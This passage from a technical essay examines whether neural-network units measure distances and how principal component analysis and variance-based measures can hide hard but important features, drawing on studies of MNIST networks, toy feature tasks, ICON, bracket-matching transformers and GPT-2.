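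The cap results are also inconclusive. One unusual image can set a unit's maximum, so a cap at half that value may affect few images. The cap also came before the activation function, so in the absolute-value networks a large negative total still produced a large output. Severe caps did reduce accuracy, which shows that the networks use differences among larger outputs, but a network that measured distances would need those differences too.

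The tests do show that these networks are sensitive to where their units' boundaries lie, and that absolute-value networks are much more sensitive than ReLU networks. Oursland explains that an absolute-value unit has its minimum only at the boundary, so a shift moves the minimum to different images, while a ReLU outputs zero for everything on one side. He also concedes that he cannot rule out intensity, because it has no agreed definition. The statistics also need care, because he calls the small effects of scaling and capping non-significant, but his tables give tiny p-values for many of them, and even for the unaltered networks, where a comparison with the baseline should find no difference.

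In a signed peer review, *Review of: "Neural Networks Use Distance Metrics"*, Valle (2025) replies that "distance" and its connection with the three alterations need clearer definitions too. Valle also found that the paper describes 784 hidden units but the code has 128, and that the size of the alterations is ambiguous. Valle does not report rerunning the code, and nobody else appears to have published a reproduction.

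### Networks built to output distances

In *Neural Networks Learn Distance Metrics* (Oursland, 2025), the constraint is on the output layer. The usual training loss rewards a network for giving the correct digit the highest score. Oursland added a second activation function after the readout, so that no output could be negative and the correct digit needed the largest one. In other networks he then reversed the sign, so that the correct digit needed the smallest output, as a distance would. All the networks had 128 hidden units, and the test accuracies are averages over 20 runs:

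| Activation function | Ordinary readout (%) | Largest output wins (%) | Smallest output wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 96.62 | 56.31 | 96.46 |
| Absolute value | 95.87 | 95.95 | 92.25 |

The exact figures are doubtful, because the paper prints the same figures for 5,000 and 50,000 passes through the training data and gives lower ones in its text, such as 47.20% for the worst network. In both sets, ReLU networks did far better when the smallest output won, as Oursland predicted, but absolute-value networks did better when the largest won.

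A familiar weakness of ReLUs explains the collapse to 56%. For each output unit, nine out of ten images show some other digit, so training mostly pushes its output down. Once the unit's total is negative for every image, its ReLU's gradient is zero and the unit cannot recover. Oursland found that a third of the output units never responded to any image. With the sign reversed, training pushes each output up for nine images out of ten, which avoids the problem. The result is therefore stronger evidence about how ReLUs learn than about whether networks tend to learn distances.

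For the absolute-value networks, Oursland blames the geometry of a single unit. Its output is zero across an entire flat boundary, so a boundary that passes through the best centre for one digit also passes through many other points, some of them close to other digits. He therefore designed an output layer, OffsetL2, that measures distance from a single point:

distance to class c = √(Σⱼ αⱼ²(hⱼ − μⱼ)²)

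Here hⱼ is the activation of hidden unit j, and each class has its own learned centre μ and learned weights α. This expression has the form of a Mahalanobis distance with a diagonal covariance matrix. The four networks with this layer reached between 97.33% and 97.61% accuracy, with little variation between runs.

The improvement shows that a distance layer works well on digits, though it may come partly from the layer's flexibility. The layer has 2,560 adjustable numbers, compared with 1,280 for a linear readout, and can form curved boundaries. With this layer, reversing the sign made almost no difference (97.33% against 97.36% with ReLUs, and 97.61% against 97.56% with absolute values). So even when the outputs were distances by construction, the networks learned about as well when the correct digit had to be the one whose learned point was farthest away. Oursland takes the similar scores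 as support for explicit centres, but they are evidence against a general preference for treating small outputs as matches.

### A sparse autoencoder without a decoder

Oursland (2026), in *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles*, starts from the distance reading and derives a sparse autoencoder that does not learn by rebuilding its input. If the units' outputs d₁, d₂, … are distances from learned patterns, at least one should be small for every image, and a loss that encourages this is

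L = −log Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ)

The rate at which L changes with dⱼ is exp(−dⱼ)/Σₖ exp(−dₖ), so units with outputs of 0, 1 and 3 receive about 71%, 26% and 4% of the correction. A statistical model that treats data as a mixture of clusters divides each point among its clusters using the same kind of shares. But as Oursland acknowledges, the formula holds for any differentiable outputs, whether or not they are distances.

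On its own, this loss has a useless solution in which every unit outputs zero for every image, and in tests on MNIST all 64 units did this. Oursland therefore added a term that rewards each unit for varying and another that penalises correlations between units. The first stopped all the units from collapsing to zero, but they were near copies of each other. The second reduced the measure of redundancy from 1,875 to 29.

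A linear classifier trained on the 64 resulting activations recognised 93.4% of test digits. Accuracy was 90.3% with an ordinary sparse autoencoder of the same hidden size, and is about 92% with raw pixels. The new network has half as many parameters as the ordinary autoencoder. Oursland tuned neither network, and the ordinary autoencoder, which was trained to reconstruct images, did so far more accurately.

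These results are weak evidence that single units measure distance, because the paper reports no classifier accuracy for a network trained with the two added terms alone. That network also had no dead units and a redundancy of 28. If its activations classified digits equally well, the distance term would have contributed nothing to the accuracy.

The activations don't fit the distance reading well. On average, only 17 of the 64 units were active for an image. Under the distance reading, an output of zero is a perfect match, so each image perfectly matched about 47 learned patterns on average. The shares were therefore spread widely, with an entropy of 3.85, the value for an even split among 47 units. To explain why so few units are active, Oursland describes the active ones as those relevant to the image, which is the intensity reading.

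### Comparing learned weights with measured components

A more direct test would compute each digit's mean and principal components from the training images and compare them with a trained network's weights. For each hidden unit and digit, it would measure the angle between the unit's weights and every component, and the mean and standard deviation of the unit's total. None of Oursland's experiments makes this comparison. The test would need a baseline, because 784 pixels yield up to 784 components for each of ten digits, and a random direction will resemble one of them slightly. I roughly calculate that a random direction's best match has a cosine of about 0.14, where 1 would be perfect alignment.

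A network can use such components without training. *Bucketed PCA Neural Networks with Neurons Mirroring Signals* (2021) describes a network whose units are set directly to each digit's measured components, and it recognises 93.49% of the test images. Oursland's ordinary trained networks reach 95% to 97%, so training evidently finds weights that work somewhat better for classification.

Rotated weights can give the same distances, so the layer as a whole could still compute a distance even if its units don't match individual components. *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?* (Chowers and Weiss, 2022) uses a measure that rotation does not affect. For each principal component of small image patches, the measure is the average squared dot product between the component and the first-layer weight vectors. If the layer equalises the variances, as Mahalanobis distance does, this average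 is inversely proportional to the variance along the component. In the two-unit example, both sets of weights give 0.125 for the component with variance 4 and 0.5 for the one with variance 1.

Chowers and Weiss found that the first layers of several trained image classifiers approximately equalise variances in this way, which is the best evidence here for part of Oursland's idea. But the same pattern appeared when the networks trained on random labels, and freezing the first layer at its random starting weights hardly affected the accuracy of deep networks. So the pattern seems to come from the statistics of images and the way gradient descent works, not from what classification requires. It also concerns patches from all images together, so it does not show that any unit measures distance from one class.

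Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, give a different account of what single units learn. They prove that in a simple ReLU network trained on round clusters whose centres lie at right angles, each hidden unit's weights approach an average of several cluster centres, and they report similar averaging on MNIST. With 100 inputs, their set-up puts each centre 10 from the origin and gives each cluster a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. If a unit has no constant and its weights average two centres, its total has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 7.07 over either cluster. Both means are therefore about seven standard deviations from the unit's boundary, so a large output signals membership in one of the two clusters, which agrees with the intensity reading.

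Yet the same unit's total averages zero over every other cluster, because their centres are at right angles to its weights, so Oursland could still call it a distance from those clusters. In a trained digit network, we could test even this interpretation by averaging each unit's total over the images of each digit. If a unit's boundary runs between the digits and its average total is not near zero for any of them, its output is not a distance from any digit's mean.

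## A network trained on an easy and a hard feature: what the main components leave out

Interpretations of a digit classifier's hidden layer are hard to check because nobody knows in advance which properties of an image the network computes. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann avoided this problem in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) by choosing the properties themselves. They trained small networks to output two features of the same input, one easy and one hard, until both outputs were correct on new inputs. Each feature determines one output, so the network needs both equally. Yet the easy feature accounts for most of the variance in the penultimate layer, and the first two principal components reflect almost nothing else.

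### Two features in one layer

Each input is a list of zeros and ones (32 of them according to the paper's main text, 64 according to its appendix). The easy feature is the value of one input, A. The hard feature depends on four others:

hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

The hard feature is 1 if an odd number of its four inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Changing any one of the four changes the answer, so knowing only three of them gives no information about it. The other inputs are random, and the network has to ignore them. In the main experiments, the easy feature, A, was copied onto four inputs so that both features used the same number of inputs. The results were similar with a single copy of A.

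The network has four hidden layers, of 256, 128, 64 and 64 units, and two outputs. Lampinen and colleagues trained it on 4,096 inputs. It learned the easy feature almost immediately and the hard one much later, and eventually made no errors on either feature for inputs outside the training set. Even before training, a linear classifier could recover the easy feature from the penultimate layer with at least 98% accuracy.

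To attribute variance to a feature, Lampinen and colleagues used linear regression to predict the activation vector from that feature's value alone. For a feature that takes two values equally often, the best prediction is the mean activation vector of the inputs that share the value. If the two means differ by a vector d, each lies |d|/2 from the overall mean, and the feature's share of the total variance V is

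R² = |d|² / 4V

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature explains over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. The two features are statistically independent, so no variance counts towards both. The variance differs about tenfold, so the easy feature's two means are about √10, or 3.2, times as far apart as the hard feature's.

Both differences affect the output. Lampinen and colleagues tested this by adding multiples of d to the activation vectors. Moving the vectors along the easy feature's d could reverse the easy answer for every input without changing any hard answer. Moving them along the hard feature's d reversed only the hard answers, unless the shift was extremely large. Reversing the hard answers took a smaller shift than reversing the easy ones.

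As in the earlier table of weighted contributions, a large output weight can make up for a small difference in activation. Suppose the easy feature puts a point at 3 or −3 on one axis, and the hard feature puts it at 1 or −1 on another. The variances are 9 and 1, so the easy feature accounts for 90% of the total. If the readout weights are 1 for the first axis and 3 for the second, both scores are 3 or −3, and the network is equally confident about both answers. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026), a study of language models, defines a direction's importance as its variance multiplied by the output's sensitivity to it, and notes that principal component analysis captures only the variance. If we measure sensitivity by the squared weight, both features in this example have an importance of 9.

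### Where the hard feature appears

In a plot of the first two components, the points form two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature. Points with different values of the hard feature are mixed together in both clusters. Someone who saw only this plot might conclude that the network computes only the easy feature.

The hard feature separates the points along the third component. Lampinen and colleagues also trained networks on more easy features. The hard feature moved to the fourth component with two easy features, the fifth with three and the sixth with four. When they kept only the leading components, it was the first to be lost. They expect simpler features to hide some of the complex ones in any ordinary plot of a network that computes hundreds of features. They also tried t-SNE, a non-linear method designed to keep neighbouring points together in the plot. It showed the hard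 feature more clearly than the top two components did, but with four easy features the pattern would have been hard to find without labels.

This concern applies to the Moral Case Classifier too. If killing changes how much freedom from a burden counts, that interaction is a non-linear feature of the case. It could lie on a late component, or on none that Guarini plotted, while the first component showed only how each feature counts on average. Late components can hold useful patterns, as Elman's eleventh did when it helped to show how clauses were embedded. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, adds that principal components must be at right angles to each other, while the features a network uses may overlap.

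Looking at single units does not solve the problem. In the network that Lampinen and colleagues examined unit by unit, most of the units with the most information about the hard feature had started with the most information about the easy one. Most of them still varied more with the easy feature after training. A researcher who labelled each unit by its strongest association would link most of these units to the easy feature and miss their information about the hard one.

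### Learning order and alternative solutions

One cause of the imbalance is that features learned earlier explain more variance. Lampinen and colleagues tested this by training a network until it had mastered the hard feature, and only then adding the easy one. The hard feature explained more variance at first. The easy feature soon overtook it, but the final gap was smaller than when both features were trained together. Training on the easy feature first made little difference, because the network learns it first anyway.

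Learning the hard feature also increased the variance of the easy one. When the network was trained on both at once, the easy feature's variance kept growing long after accuracy on that feature was perfect, particularly while accuracy on the hard feature was improving fastest. The paper describes this as a cooperative pressure but does not establish how it works.

The other cause is that a network can compute a non-linear feature in several ways. Exclusive-or (XOR), the two-input version of the hard feature, is 1 if exactly one of X and Y is 1. One pair of hidden units could compute "X or Y" and "X and Y", and the readout could subtract the second from the first. Another pair could compute "X but not Y" and "Y but not X", and the readout could add them.

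| X, Y | XOR | Units for "or" and "and" | Units for "only X" and "only Y" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 0, 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1, 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1, 1 | 0 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

The first pair of units gives the same activations whether only X or only Y is 1. The second pair distinguishes those two cases but gives the same activations whether both X and Y are 1 or neither is. Each pair discards information that the other keeps, so no transformation, linear or nonlinear, can turn one pair's activations into the other's.

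This also lowers the variance that the regression attributes to XOR. In the first solution, the mean activation vectors are (0.5, 0.5) when XOR is 0 and (1, 0) when it is 1, so |d|²/4 is 0.125. The total variance is 0.375, so XOR explains only a third of the variance in a layer that only computes XOR. The second solution gives the same figure. By contrast, A would explain all the variance in a unit that copied it.

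Lampinen and colleagues allowed for this by replacing the hard feature in the regression with a separate label for each of the 16 patterns that W, X, Y and Z can form. Any function of the four inputs is a weighted sum of these labels, so the regression captures the hard feature and any intermediate steps used to compute it. In the XOR example, the four possible patterns explain 100% of the variance. The gap remained large in networks trained on both features together. It disappeared in networks trained on the hard feature first, and for some hard features it reversed slightly.

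This version of the measure overestimates the variance explained by the hard feature, because it also counts variation with W, X, Y and Z that does not help compute the answer. Before training, the 16 patterns already explained more variance than the easy feature did. The result therefore supports the two proposed causes but cannot show exactly how much each contributes.

### Frequency, position and kind of network

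A feature's frequency also affects how much variance it explains. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on two easy and two hard features. One feature of each kind appeared in 50% of inputs and the other in 10%. The rare features explained less variance than the common ones of the same difficulty, although the networks output all four perfectly. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the network learns common features earlier because they affect more of its training updates.

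Part of this effect comes from how often each feature occurs, as with the rare phrases in the moral cases. A feature that shifts the activation vector by a in a proportion p of inputs has a variance of p(1 − p)a², which is 0.25a² for the common feature and 0.09a² for the rare one. The common feature would thus explain 2.8 times as much variance even if the network encoded both in the same way. Measuring both on a test set where each was present half the time would remove this part of the difference.

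Lampinen and colleagues tested the effect of output position with transformers that read a string of 40 letters and then gave eight answers about it, one after another. Just before the output, features that were answered earlier generally explained more variance. The order of the answers had little effect in the part of the network that reads the string. In transformers trained on English sentences, features with many possible values, such as which noun was the subject, explained more variance near the output than features with two values, such as whether that noun was singular or plural.

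The easy feature does not always account for more variance than the hard one. Some image classifiers with connections that skip layers devoted more variance to an object's shape than to its colour, although they learned colour first. Colour and texture again accounted for more variance when the images contained other objects and the network had to give only yes-or-no answers. In the small networks, randomly switching off units during training could produce a slight bias towards the hard feature with some training algorithms. Therefore, no general correction factor can convert a feature's share of variance into its importance.

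### Similar geometry, different tasks

The imbalance can make comparisons between networks misleading. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on different pairs of features and compared them by correlating one network's list of Euclidean distances with another's, which is in effect Laakso and Cottrell's measure. Two networks that both computed hard features could look less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only easy ones. Other measures of distance and correlation gave similar results.

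Lampinen and colleagues describe another comparison, between networks that learned both features, networks that learned only the easy one, and networks that learned only the hard one. Those that learned both looked very similar to the networks trained only on the easy feature and very different from those trained only on the hard one, even though they performed both tasks. The networks trained only on the hard feature did not look particularly similar even to each other.

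The two solutions for XOR show how this can happen. Across the four inputs, the correlation between their lists of distances is −0.79. A network whose two hidden units copy X and Y has a correlation of −0.32 with each solution. So by this measure, two networks that compute XOR are less similar to each other than either is to a network that only copies its inputs.

Mahalanobis distance would correct some of the imbalance. In the example with positions of ±3 and ±1, it measures each axis in units of its own overall standard deviation, which puts the two values of each feature two units apart. The hard feature then counts as much as the easy one, but so does every other direction that varies, including up to 62 that have no effect on the two outputs. Lampinen and colleagues similarly say that measures that ignore variance would introduce another large bias, because many components are noise.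 Mahalanobis distance also could not make the two XOR solutions match, because no linear transformation connects them.

### Whether this is a bias

The analyses are arguably accurate, since the features do differ. The network computes them in different ways, and because the hard feature accounts for less variance, a smaller disturbance is enough to reverse the hard answer. When Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the penultimate layer to predict a label that both features predicted equally well, the classifiers relied more on the easy feature if the features were highly predictive. A network trained on both tasks also resembles one trained on the easy task partly because the two networks share a computation.

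Lampinen and colleagues are sympathetic to this view, but they answer that the inferences are biased whether or not the network is. A researcher who uses principal components to find out what a network computes will tend to find the easy features and miss the hard ones. The easy features are real and affect the output, so the researcher's conclusions can be correct but incomplete.

This answer is convincing, because the reply defends only what the plot includes and does not help someone find out whether the plot has left anything out. Intervening on the network does not fully solve that problem either. Researchers usually choose which direction to alter by looking at components, clusters or regressions, so they may never test a feature with little variance. A strong intervention on one feature can also override the influence of another. Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing the system's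 behaviour as completely as possible and checking which parts of it the known features explain. In their small network, this would quickly show that the easy feature accounts for only one of the two outputs.

### Computing with encrypted values

Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption as an extreme example of how little a system's internal values may reveal about what it computes. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Each intermediate result is also encrypted, so only someone with the key can read it.

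A simplified version of a scheme they cite, published by Marten van Dijk and others in 2010, can even compute the hard feature. The secret key is an odd number, such as 101. The scheme encrypts m, which is zero or one, as 101q + 2r + m, where q and r are random whole numbers and r is small. It decrypts the result by dividing by 101 and checking whether the remainder is odd.

Suppose W, X, Y and Z are 1, 0, 1 and 1, and their encrypted values are 714, 408, 912 and 213. The encrypted values add up to 2,247, which leaves a remainder of 25 when divided by 101. The remainder is odd, so the answer is 1, which is correct for three ones. The computer added the numbers without needing the key. If q is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 9 and r any number from 0 to 5, the original value m explains about 0.0003% of the variance in its encrypted version. The rest is random variation that doesn't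 affect the final answer.

The example proves that a system can compute reliably with values that look like noise to principal component analysis. It does not show that trained networks do this, and Lampinen and colleagues note that such computation is too slow for many practical uses. The example also cannot describe the penultimate layer of an accurate classifier. The linear readout can only take a weighted sum of that layer's values, so the layer must hold the answer in a form that a weighted sum can recover, even if the answer accounts for little of the variance. Earlier layers don't have this restriction.

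### Dividing the variance among named concepts

The regressions of Lampinen and colleagues work because their features are independent. In real data, features are often correlated, and a network may learn a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not a sound basis for it. For instance, a skin-cancer classifier might rely on a ruler in the photograph. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, propose finding shortcuts by dividing a layer's variance among a list of named concepts.

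ICON first scales every hidden unit and every concept to a variance of 1. It then finds a direction in activation space and a weighted combination of concepts that vary together as much as possible, removes what they account for, and repeats the search. The concepts include the correct answer. Along each direction, ICON assigns variance to the concept with the largest weight first, and assigns later concepts only the variance that earlier ones left unexplained. Suppose sex alone explains 30% of the variance along a direction, income alone explains 12%, and the two together explain 31%. If sex has the larger weight, ICON assigns 30% to sex and 1% to income. It counts the variance that the concepts don't explain as a separate share.

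Rane and colleagues tested this on skin-cancer classifiers by adding a microscope lens to some of the training images of melanoma. As they added the lens to more of these images, its share of the explained variance in the outputs rose from about zero to 43%. They also took a classifier trained without the lens and tested it on images in which the lens and melanoma were correlated. ICON gave the lens less than 1% in the last two layers, while a linear probe, which measures how well a concept can be predicted from the activations, gave it up to 12%.

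ICON attributed the output of a classifier that predicted binge drinking from brain scans mainly to the person's sex. The classifier was right 60.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A new classifier, trained on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, was right only 53.3% of the time, which supports ICON's attribution.

ICON therefore helps separate correlated concepts, but in hidden layers it still has the problem that Lampinen and colleagues identified, because it measures shares of variance. Scaling the units prevents a few highly variable ones from dominating, but the easy feature also dominates within most single units. If a researcher gave ICON the hard feature as a concept, that feature would probably still get a small share of the penultimate layer's variance. If the researcher listed only W, X, Y and Z, the hard feature would be missing altogether, because it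 is uncorrelated with each of them, and its variance would fall in the unexplained share. In the skin-cancer classifiers, that share was about 80% or more in every hidden layer.

Rane and colleagues' main accuracy test has the same limitation. They built simulated images from known causes and compared ICON's results with the true share of each layer's variance that came from each cause. ICON's error in the penultimate layer was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 for the best alternative. This shows that ICON measures variance accurately, but not that concepts with more variance matter more to the network's answer. Concepts that were visible in the images but irrelevant to the answer accounted for 32% to 46% of the variance in that layer, but only 1% or 2% in the output.

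ICON's shares are easiest to interpret at the output layer, because variance in a score is variation in the network's output. For the two outputs of Lampinen and colleagues' network, ICON should give the easy and hard features about half each, since each feature determines one output and scaling makes the outputs equally variable. Comparing this with the penultimate layer would show that the hard feature matters far more than its 5% share there suggests, but only if the hard feature was included in the list of features to measure.

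A concept that explains little of the variance can still matter, even in a network's output. For a network that estimates people's age from brain scans, ICON attributed about 77% of the variance in the estimate to actual age and left about 22% unexplained. A separate statistical test found that the estimate also depended on the date of the scan, reaction time and how often the person drank alcohol. These three concepts ranked next after age in ICON, but their shares were only 0.4%, 0.1% and 0.1%. Two more concepts also had shares of about 0.1%, but the test found no significant dependence on either.

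## Keeping only the main components: does the network still work?

A plot of the leading components leaves out all the others. To find out whether the omission matters, a researcher can make the network do without them too. The first step is to compute the mean activation vector m and the components v₁, v₂, … from a sample of inputs. The researcher then replaces every activation vector by its projection onto the first k components,

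h′ = m + y₁v₁ + … + yₖvₖ

where the y's are the vector's scores, and runs the remaining layers with their weights unchanged. If the outputs stay the same, the network did not need the discarded directions for those inputs.

In the earlier four-point example, keeping only the first component leaves (5, 5) and (1, 1) where they are and moves both (4, 2) and (2, 4) to (3, 3). With output weights of 1 and −1, the scores of the two moved points change from 2 and −2 to 0. Keeping only the second component instead leaves all four scores unchanged.

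Many studies instead train a new classifier on the component scores, which tests whether the scores contain the information, not whether the network uses it. For example, a new classifier could easily separate (5, 5) from (1, 1) by their scores on the first component, although the network gives both points a score of 0. A new classifier can also put large weights on small differences, while the projection test keeps the network's own weights. A weakness of the projection test is that the output may change because the replacement vectors are unlike any that the later layers received in training, not only because information was lost.

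### Image classifiers that need few components

The evidence in favour of the leading components comes mostly from image classifiers. Harley, Stinis and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis*, trained new classifiers at nine points in a ResNet-18, which classified 92.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. They used three kinds of classifier on varying numbers of components:

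- The nearest-neighbour classifier finds the 10 training images with the closest activation vectors and compares their classes.
- The nearest-centre classifier picks the class with the closest mean.
- The support vector machine draws flat boundaries between the classes with as much room on either side as possible.

In the first half of the network, the nearest-centre classifier reached its best accuracy with about 100 components and stayed there. The nearest-neighbour classifier peaked at about the same number and then got worse. The support vector machine kept improving until it had all the components and ended up the most accurate.

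Euclidean distance probably explains much of this. As with pooled Mahalanobis distance, a component along which the class means nearly coincide hardly affects which mean is nearest. But thousands of such components add noise to the distances between individual images, which harms the nearest-neighbour classifier. A support vector machine can give a low-variance component a large weight and use whatever information it contains. The figure of 100 components therefore applies to classifiers that rely on distance, and the layers held useful information beyond those 100.

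From the fifth of the network's eight blocks onwards, all three classifiers matched the network's own accuracy with ten components or fewer. In the last three blocks, two or three components were enough to reach 90% of that accuracy. Throughout the second half of the network, the components needed to reach that 90% held only 20% to 40% of the variance. Harley and colleagues attribute this to neural collapse, which is consistent with these percentages. If ten class means are equally far apart, their variance spreads evenly over nine dimensions, at 11% each, so two or three dimensions hold 22% to 33%. Ten classes can remain separate in so few dimensions only if their clusters are tight. In the network that Kamoi and Kobayashi studied, nine components gave a new classifier 94% accuracy. But neither result comes from running the original network on projected vectors.

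In *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) removed principal components or individual units from the layers of AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, and measured its accuracy. In most layers, removing the highest-variance components lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of highest-variance units.

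This comparison favours components, because the first k components explain more variance than any other k directions at right angles to each other. In one layer, 42 components explained 80% of the variance, while explaining the same share took 2,782 units. So removing a leading component is a much larger change than removing a unit. Comparing removals that take away equal amounts of variance would be fairer.

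Dey and colleagues also tested whether people could interpret the components. They arranged images in order along a component or a unit, and showed 22 participants the ordered sequence next to a shuffled one. In every layer, participants were better on average at picking out the ordered sequence for components than for units. So people could see a gradual change along the components, but this doesn't establish that they could name the change or that the network relied on it. Single units are also a weak standard for comparison, since they can respond to mixtures of features, as Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) point out in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*.

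Principal components did less well in a test with a known answer. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020), much the same group built a layer of 28 stripe detectors that differed in the frequency, angle and phase of the stripes they responded to most strongly. Principal component analysis recovered frequency and phase but missed angle. Independent component analysis looks for directions whose scores are statistically independent, and these directions need not be at right angles. It recovered all three properties. The researchers judged each match by eye, and they warn that this invites confirmation bias.

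### A match that breaks on new inputs

Agreement between the original and the projected network can also depend on the inputs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers on sequences of brackets. Each closing bracket had to match the most recent bracket still open, so after "([]" the only closing bracket allowed was ")". The training set had 200,000 sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep.

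The transformers had two layers, each with one attention head. In attention, every token has a query vector and a key vector, and the dot product of one token's query with another's key determines how much information passes between them. The first layer appeared to compute how deeply nested each bracket was, and the second used this depth to find the most recent unmatched bracket.

Friedman and colleagues simplified only the queries and keys of the second layer. In one version, they projected these vectors onto a few leading directions, which they found by singular value decomposition, a close relative of principal component analysis. In the other, they replaced each vector with the nearest of a few cluster centres. They computed the directions and the centres from 1,000 training sequences.

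With four dimensions, the simplified network made almost exactly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, it often disagreed with the original, which was still nearly perfect, and the cluster centres also matched less well. On sequences nested more than ten deep, the original was right about 75% of the time. A version with eight dimensions did poorly on some brackets at depths 11 and 12 that the original handled correctly. The leading directions captured coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, which may be enough for familiar sequences but not for harder ones.

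A simplified network can also perform better than the original. Friedman and colleagues made each token take information only from the token with the highest attention weight, a simplification that requires no sample of data. The simplified network matched the original on new arrangements but did slightly better on deeper nesting. Someone who studied only the simplified network would have overestimated how well the original handles deep nesting.

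They repeated the projection test on four-layer transformers trained on Java to predict the next character of code. The simplified versions matched the original networks better on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The match was not noticeably worse on Java code nested more deeply than in training, perhaps because the surrounding code gives other clues to the correct bracket.

The largest gap occurred when the network had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Reducing one attention head from 64 dimensions to 16 lowered agreement on the characters in these names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. That head appeared to copy whatever had followed an earlier occurrence of the same text. Each test simplified only one head, so simplifying a whole network could produce larger gaps.

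### 99% of the variance in GPT-2

For language models, the usual measure of damage is perplexity. The model gives a probability p to each token that actually comes next, and over N tokens

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N)/N)

A model that chose evenly among 47 tokens, one of them always correct, would have a perplexity of 47. Lower is better.

GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 768 activations per token between its blocks. After block 3, just two principal components hold 90% of their variance. *Variance Is Not Importance* reports what happened when its author, Samuel Salfati, projected the activation vectors at blocks 3 to 8. The last column is the reciprocal of the perplexity:

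| Dimensions kept | Share of variance (%) | Perplexity | Typical probability of the actual next token (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 768 | 100 | 47 | 2.1 |
| 256 | about 99.9 | 145 | 0.69 |
| 64 | about 99 | 524 | 0.19 |
| 8 | about 95 | 3,441 | 0.03 |

Keeping 99% of the variance makes the model's predictions about 11 times worse by this measure, and even 99.9% is not enough. The paper gives one result for all six blocks. If the projections all happened in the same run, errors from earlier blocks fed into later ones, and projecting at a single block would worsen the predictions less.

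The paper defines a direction's importance as its variance multiplied by its sensitivity, but its measurements do not fit this formula. Small amounts of noise had roughly the same effect in all 768 directions, averaged over tokens. If sensitivity is uniform and two directions hold 90% of the variance, those two also hold 90% of the importance, and keeping only those two should do little harm. The paper instead concludes that importance is spread broadly. The projection results support this, but the formula, applied to averages over all tokens, does not. These averages are misleading if a few unusual tokens account for most of the variance.

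### How a few tokens create a dominant component

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) describes such tokens. Transformers often produce enormous values on a few hidden units at a few positions, such as the start of a text. These massive activations depend little on the text, and they make later tokens attend heavily to those positions.

Suppose one unit has an activation of 1,000 for one token in 100 and 0 for the rest, and the other 767 units each have a variance of 1. The first unit's variance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000² = 9,900, so if the units vary independently, the first component explains 93% of the total variance. But its score is the same for 99 tokens out of 100, so a network that kept only this component would pass identical vectors to its next layer for all of those tokens.

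The first component's measured share of the variance is about this large in the middle layers of Pythia, a family of open language models: 93.4% in the version with 160 million parameters, 96.4% with 1.4 billion and 95.7% with 6.9 billion. In GPT-2 it is 97.0%. The share differs between layers, and at the last block of the 1.4-billion-parameter model it is only 11%. The effect also occurs in the image transformer DINOv2, where the first component explains 96.2% of the variance across image patches. Adding extra tokens that take over the massive activations reduces this to about 4%.

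When one component dominates, the percentage of explained variance is misleading about the others. If the first component holds a share s of the variance and the projection keeps it, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is the total unexplained share divided by 1 − s. With Delisle and Tan's 97% for GPT-2, a projection that keeps 99% of the total variance discards a third of the variance outside the first component. The two studies used different texts, and in Salfati's figures two components hold only 90%, so the projection would discard a tenth of the variance outside those two. In either case, it discards much more than 1% of what distinguishes ordinary words.

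The model uses massive activations to direct attention, so deleting the dominant component is not a good solution. However, the component's variance gives little information about how the model distinguishes one word from another. Leaving the first position out of the analysis sometimes helps. In Llama-3.1-8B, this reduces the first component's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stays at 99.7%.

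### Why the results differ

For a linear readout with weights w, one can calculate the damage from a projection exactly. Dropping every component after the first k changes the score by the sum of (wᵀvᵢ)yᵢ over the dropped components. On the data used to compute the components, the average squared change is

Σ (wᵀvᵢ)² λᵢ, for i greater than k

where λᵢ is the variance along component i. A large readout weight can therefore make up for a small variance, as in the network with an easy and a hard feature.

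In a collapsed image classifier with ten classes, variance and output sensitivity are both concentrated in the nine dimensions of the class means. GPT-2 chooses among about 50,000 tokens, so its output weights can use all 768 directions, including those with very little variance. Before the last layer, the output's sensitivity also varies from one input to another, so a direction can be essential for some tokens and irrelevant for most. Averaging over tokens hides this difference.

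The formula also depends on the data. For new inputs, the average squared score along each dropped component replaces λᵢ and may be much larger. If a researcher computed components from only (5, 5) and (1, 1), the first would explain 100% of the variance, and projecting onto it would leave both points unchanged. But the projection would move a new input, (4, 2), to (3, 3), and with output weights of 1 and −1, the output would fall from 2 to 0. Friedman and colleagues suggest that computing the directions from more varied data might narrow some of the gaps they found. Features that vary little even in that data could still be lost.

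This test would suit Guarini's Moral Case Classifier. The first component of its hidden layer separates the verdicts, but this shows only that the information is present. Running the network with just the 14 plotted components, and then with just the first, would show how well it can still classify cases. The components should be computed from some of the 326 cases and the network tested on others, preferably ones with combinations of motives and consequences absent from the first set. Because the network is recurrent, the result would also depend on whether the hidden layer was projected onto the components after every phrase or only at the end.

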